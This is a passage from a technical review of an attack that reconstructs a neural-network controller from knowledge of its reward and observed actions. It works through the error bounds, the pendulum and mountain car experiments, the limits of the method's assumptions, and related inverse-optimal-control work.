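Every critical point passes the slope test in step 4, because its true slopes are zero and the estimates are off by at most eⱼ. When the solver finds nothing more, θ* is therefore within b of some candidate. (The published formula requires a new candidate to be b away from at least one earlier candidate, but the proof needs it to be b away from all of them.)

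Let G bound how fast the action at any state changes with the parameters. If a candidate's parameters are within b of θ*, its action differs from the original policy's by at most G·b at every state. Choosing b = ψ/G therefore guarantees a uniform error of at most ψ. This step uses no sampled states, so poor coverage of the state space does not weaken it.

For example, suppose a tank controller has one parameter, with π_θ = −θ(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the displacements from the resting state, and θ* = 2. Suppose also that the slope of J is −(θ − 0.5)(θ − 1)(θ − 2), so J has peaks at 0.5 and 2 and a trough at 1. |x₁ + x₂| never exceeds 1, so G = 1 and b = 0.04. If the estimated slope is exact but the attacker allows a margin of 0.05, three ranges of θ pass the test: 0.44 to 0.59, 0.88 to 1.09 and 1.96 to 2.03. With candidates at least 0.04 apart, the list has at most 12 entries.

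### The error margin, term by term

The margin for each slope is

e = c·L_g + 2m̄/c + ζ + η·(L_ĝ + L_g̃).

- c·L_g covers the change in the true slope over the step c. L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the true slope.
- 2m̄/c covers errors in the approximate J. Each slope estimate uses two values, each off by up to m̄, and divides their difference by c.
- ζ is the largest error of the fitted function at the grid points.
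- η·(L_ĝ + L_g̃) covers the parameters between grid points. η is the grid size, and L_ĝ and L_g̃ are the Lipschitz constants of the fitted slope and the estimated slope.

A smaller step reduces the first term but increases the second. Both experiments use c = 0.05, which makes the second term 40·m̄. In the pendulum experiment, the reward subtracts 0.001 times the square of the torque. If the attacker thinks the factor is 0.002, then with torques up to 2 and γ = 0.99, its J can be off by as much as 0.4, which makes the second term 16.

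The last term needs a small correction, with L_g in place of L_g̃. The error in the attacker's J is bounded but may jump from one parameter value to the next, in which case the estimated slope has no finite Lipschitz constant. L_g works because the proof can compare the true slope at a grid point with the true slope nearby. Also, η has to be the largest distance from any parameter setting to the grid. With 11 parameters, that is 1.66 times the spacing between neighbouring grid points.

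### Discarding candidates that contradict the observations

In the second, online phase, the attacker watches the plant and, at each state observed, discards every candidate whose action differs from the observed action by more than ψ. The good candidate always remains because its action is within ψ of the policy's at every state.

In the tank example, the controller returns −0.8 at x = (0.3, 0.1), where a candidate with parameter θ̂ returns −0.4·θ̂. This sample rules out every candidate whose θ̂ is not between 1.9 and 2.1, which leaves at most two of the 12. Since θ is the only unknown parameter, the attacker could have solved for it directly from this sample. The list of candidates matters for neural networks, because samples alone can't rule out bumps between the sampled points.

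Sajid and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of control problems. In one, a motor swings up a pendulum and balances it. In the other, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. They trained both controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran the online phase 25 times from different starting states, with 150 observations per run.

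| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidate spacing b | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Candidates after the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates within b of θ* | 5 | 7 |
| Survivors per run | 1 to 13 | 2 to 23 |
| Mean number of survivors | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Largest error found for the best survivor in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The observations eliminated more than 99% of the candidates in every run. The pendulum result is also accurate in absolute terms, since the torque ranges from −2 to 2 and ψ is 1% of that range. The mountain car result is much weaker, because the action in Gym's version of the task ranges from −1 to 1 and ψ is over a quarter of that range. A copy that always returned 0 would never be wrong by more than 1.

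One mountain car run left three candidates, numbered 3599, 6250 and 6252, which all stayed within 0.55 of the original along the observed path. In a test on states from across the whole state space, candidates 6250 and 6252 stayed within this threshold, but candidate 3599 did not. Candidate 3599 had survived the run only because the car never visited the states where it exceeded the threshold.

### From a list of survivors to a certified copy

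The theorem guarantees that at least one survivor is within ψ everywhere, but it doesn't identify which one. The researchers could pick out the best survivor by comparing the survivors with the original controller. The attacker doesn't have that controller and could easily choose candidate 3599.

However, the attacker has all the survivors' weights, so they can compare the survivors with one another using the previous section's exact methods for comparing two ReLU networks. If no two survivors differ by more than D at any state, each is within ψ + D of the original. If there is only one survivor, as in at least one pendulum run, it is certified to be within ψ of the original, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

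Disagreements between survivors also show which states would be worth observing. If two survivors differ by more than 2ψ at a state, the original's action there must differ from at least one of theirs by more than ψ, so a single observation eliminates at least one survivor. For the mountain car list, an attacker who could query such states would need at most 9,135 queries to reach the point where no two survivors differ by more than 2ψ anywhere. Every remaining survivor would then be within 3ψ of the original. A passive attacker has to wait for the plant to visit these states, which may never happen.

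### States that training did not visit

The reward constrains a policy only at states that the training runs visit, because J doesn't depend on actions anywhere else. Suppose the tank's training runs stay within 0.2 of the centre of the square. The five-neuron bump around (0.8, 0.3) lies outside this disc, so changing its height doesn't change J. If the other parameters are at a local maximum of J, every bump height gives a critical point of J.

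The theorem remains true in this case but is of little help to the attacker. If Θ allows heights that put the action at (0.8, 0.3) anywhere between −2 and 2, the list needs at least 50 candidates for every possible action there to be within 0.04 of some candidate's. Observations near the resting state can't eliminate any of these candidates, and some of their actions at (0.8, 0.3) differ by almost 4.

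How much knowing the reward helps therefore depends on how widely the controller explored during training. Gym's pendulum starts at a random angle anywhere on the circle, so its controller sees far more states than the controller of a plant that always starts near its resting state. An attacker who wants to push a plant into states the controller never trained on gains the least from knowing the reward.

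### Whether training ends at a critical point

The guarantee also fails if training stopped early. Suppose the tank's designers stopped at θ* = 1.9, where the slope of J is 0.126. No listed candidate can be closer to θ* than 1.96, so every candidate has a uniform error of at least 0.06, above the threshold of 0.04. The attacker can't detect this from the sample at x = (0.3, 0.1), where a candidate at 1.97 differs from the controller by only 0.028. The attacker would keep this candidate and wrongly believe that the list contained a copy within 0.04.

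Adding 0.126 to the margin would fix this, but it would raise the maximum number of candidates from 12 to 32. The attacker would also have to know how large the slope was when training stopped.

Convergence guarantees for PPO are limited. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, describe its convergence as largely an open question. They prove that, with exact gradients, the smallest gradient during training falls to a level that depends on the step size and on how often the algorithm reuses its data, though the final gradient may be larger. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, include more of the algorithm's components, but their bound also does not shrink to zero, and they state that it does not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

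PPO may also approach a slightly different maximum from that of J. Döring and colleagues note that most implementations leave out a discount factor that belongs in the gradient of J. This may not hurt the controller's performance, but an attacker who looks for zeros of the exact gradient could be looking in the wrong place. PPO also trains policies that choose actions at random from a distribution, while the J in the attack describes a controller that always returns the same action at a given state, so the two objectives can have different critical points.

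Experiments outside control problems show that a network can keep improving without approaching a critical point. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the gradients as several networks trained. The gradients shrank for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a small image data set, and for the language model BERT. They hardly shrank for the language model GPT-2 and grew for a network trained on ImageNet, a large image data set, although both networks were still improving.

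### Smoothness in the parameters

To calculate the error margin, Sajid and colleagues assume bounds on the reward and on the first and second derivatives of the network's action with respect to its parameters. ReLU networks violate the second-derivative condition because they have no second derivative at their kinks. A tanh network would satisfy it on a bounded parameter set.

Even then, J may not be smooth. Suppose a run lasts one step, the controller always returns θ, and the reward is 1 if the action is positive and 0 otherwise. All three assumptions hold, but J jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 0 and has no derivative there. The mountain car task has a similar jump because it gives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. Averaging over random starting states can smooth out such jumps, but the stated assumptions don't guarantee it. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao,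 2023) shows that for some systems J is so irregular that it has no gradient to estimate.

In the experiments, Sajid and colleagues estimated G and the other Lipschitz constants from data, which has the same problem as estimating L from sampled actions. If G is too low, the candidates are too far apart. If L_g is too low, the margin is too small and θ* may be missing from the list. They ran the final check on random states, so the largest error they found, 0.037 for the pendulum, is only a lower bound on the true uniform error.

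### A grid over parameters instead of states

The attack replaces a grid over the state space with one over the parameter space, which usually has many more dimensions. The pendulum's controller has three layers and, in the study's notation, 11 parameters. With three inputs, that would mean hidden layers of one and two neurons. If 11 is instead the number of neurons per layer, the network has 188 parameters.

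The mountain car controller has three layers with 13 neurons per layer. With two inputs, two hidden layers and a single output, it has 13 × 3 + 13 × 14 + 14 = 235 parameters.

| Grid values per parameter | 11 parameters | 235 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 5.5 × 10⁷⁰ |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 10²³⁵ |
| 100 | 10²² | 10⁴⁷⁰ |

Each grid point requires one evaluation of J plus one more for every parameter. With 11 parameters and ten values for each, a full grid takes 1.2 trillion evaluations, or 38 years at a thousand per second. Many computers could share this work because it doesn't require running the plant. A full grid for 235 parameters is infeasible even with two values for each.

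The study doesn't report the grid size η, the bounds of Θ, the value of m̄ or the solver, so it's unclear how the researchers covered the mountain car's parameter space. The pendulum's 2,047 candidates are one fewer than the 2,048 points of a grid with two values per parameter, which may be a coincidence.

The length of the mountain car list, 9,136 candidates, is also hard to explain. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes θ but not the policy. Two hidden layers of 13 neurons each allow (13!)², or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹, orderings, and if one ordering gives a critical point, so do all the others. A complete list needs a candidate within 0.37 of each of these critical points that lies in Θ. The list could be complete only if Θ excludes nearly all of them or if many neurons are so similar that one candidate covers a huge number of orderings. Otherwise,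 the solver stopped before the list was complete, and the theorem does not apply.

In ReLU networks, weights of different scales can also give the same policy, as in the kink example. Each critical point therefore belongs to a continuous family, and a complete list has to cover the whole family at spacing b. An attacker could avoid much of this repetition by fixing the order and scale of the neurons in advance, but the study does not describe such a step.

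### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Sajid and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a good approximation of the objective. Other attacks infer parts of it from behaviour. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack on systems that repeatedly choose from a list of options, such as recommendation systems. The attacker sees the inputs and choices but not the rewards. It fits a reward function that makes the observed choices likely, uses that function to build a copy of the victim, and uses the copy to plan small changes to the inputs. The paper's main guarantees concern how much reward the victim loses, and its analysis of the copy doesn't bound the copy's error at every input.

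Fan and colleagues infer a safety constraint along with their stand-in controller. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two other approaches. Stealthy Imitation gradually moves its queries to the controller towards the states that the controller normally encounters. A method by Chen and colleagues identifies the training algorithm from sequences of actions, then trains a copy to produce similar runs. Both are meant to produce copies that behave like the original in normal use, and the survey describes no uniform error bound for either.

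Inverse optimal control has a more developed theory. It assumes that a controller minimises a total cost and works backwards from its actions to that cost. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume that the observer knows the dynamics and that the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, such as squared angle and squared torque. The unknowns are the weights and a function V(s), the lowest expected future cost from state s. Together they define the excess cost of an action:

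q(s, a) = cost of taking a in s + α·(expected V at the next state) − V(s),

where α is the discount factor. An optimal action has an excess cost of zero, and no action has a negative one. The method looks for weights and a V that keep q from going below zero for every state and action while making it as small as possible, on average, for the observed ones. Representing q and V by polynomials turns this into a convex problem, so the solver can't get stuck at a local optimum.

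The recovered cost may still be wrong. For example, a controller that always returns 0 is optimal for both a cost of a² and a cost of a⁴. The method can still recover the policy by fitting a network to the recorded actions and penalising actions with a high excess cost. The paper proves that the network's mean squared error over the visited states tends to zero as the number of runs and the degree of the polynomials grow, provided the network can represent the original policy. The proof gives no rate, so it doesn't bound even the average error after any finite number of runs.

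In a simulated pendulum experiment, about 100 samples brought the error in the cost weights down to 5% with low-degree polynomials and 2% with higher-degree ones. More data made no visible difference, because the polynomial approximation had become the main source of error. Another experiment inferred the cost from pendulums that started with angles and speeds between −2 and 2, using a slightly wrong model of the dynamics. In a test run starting at an angle of 3, a controller based on the inferred cost did better than a network trained to imitate the actions. This supports using the inferred cost to extrapolate beyond the data, but the comparison covers only one starting state.

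*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, handles noisy recordings when the noise distribution is known. The guarantee again holds only in the limit, and it assumes that the recordings miss no state that the controller visits with non-negligible probability.

A uniform bound would require bounding the error in the estimated excess cost for every state and action. Suppose this error is at most ε, and the true excess cost of an action at distance r from the best one is always at least κr²/2. The action that minimises the estimated excess cost then has a true excess cost of at most 2ε, so it is within 2√(ε/κ) of the best action. For κ = 1, keeping this distance within ψ = 0.04 requires an estimate that is accurate to 0.0004 everywhere. If two different actions are tied for best, as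 for the robot facing an obstacle, no positive κ exists, and even a tiny error in the estimated cost can make the copy choose the other action.
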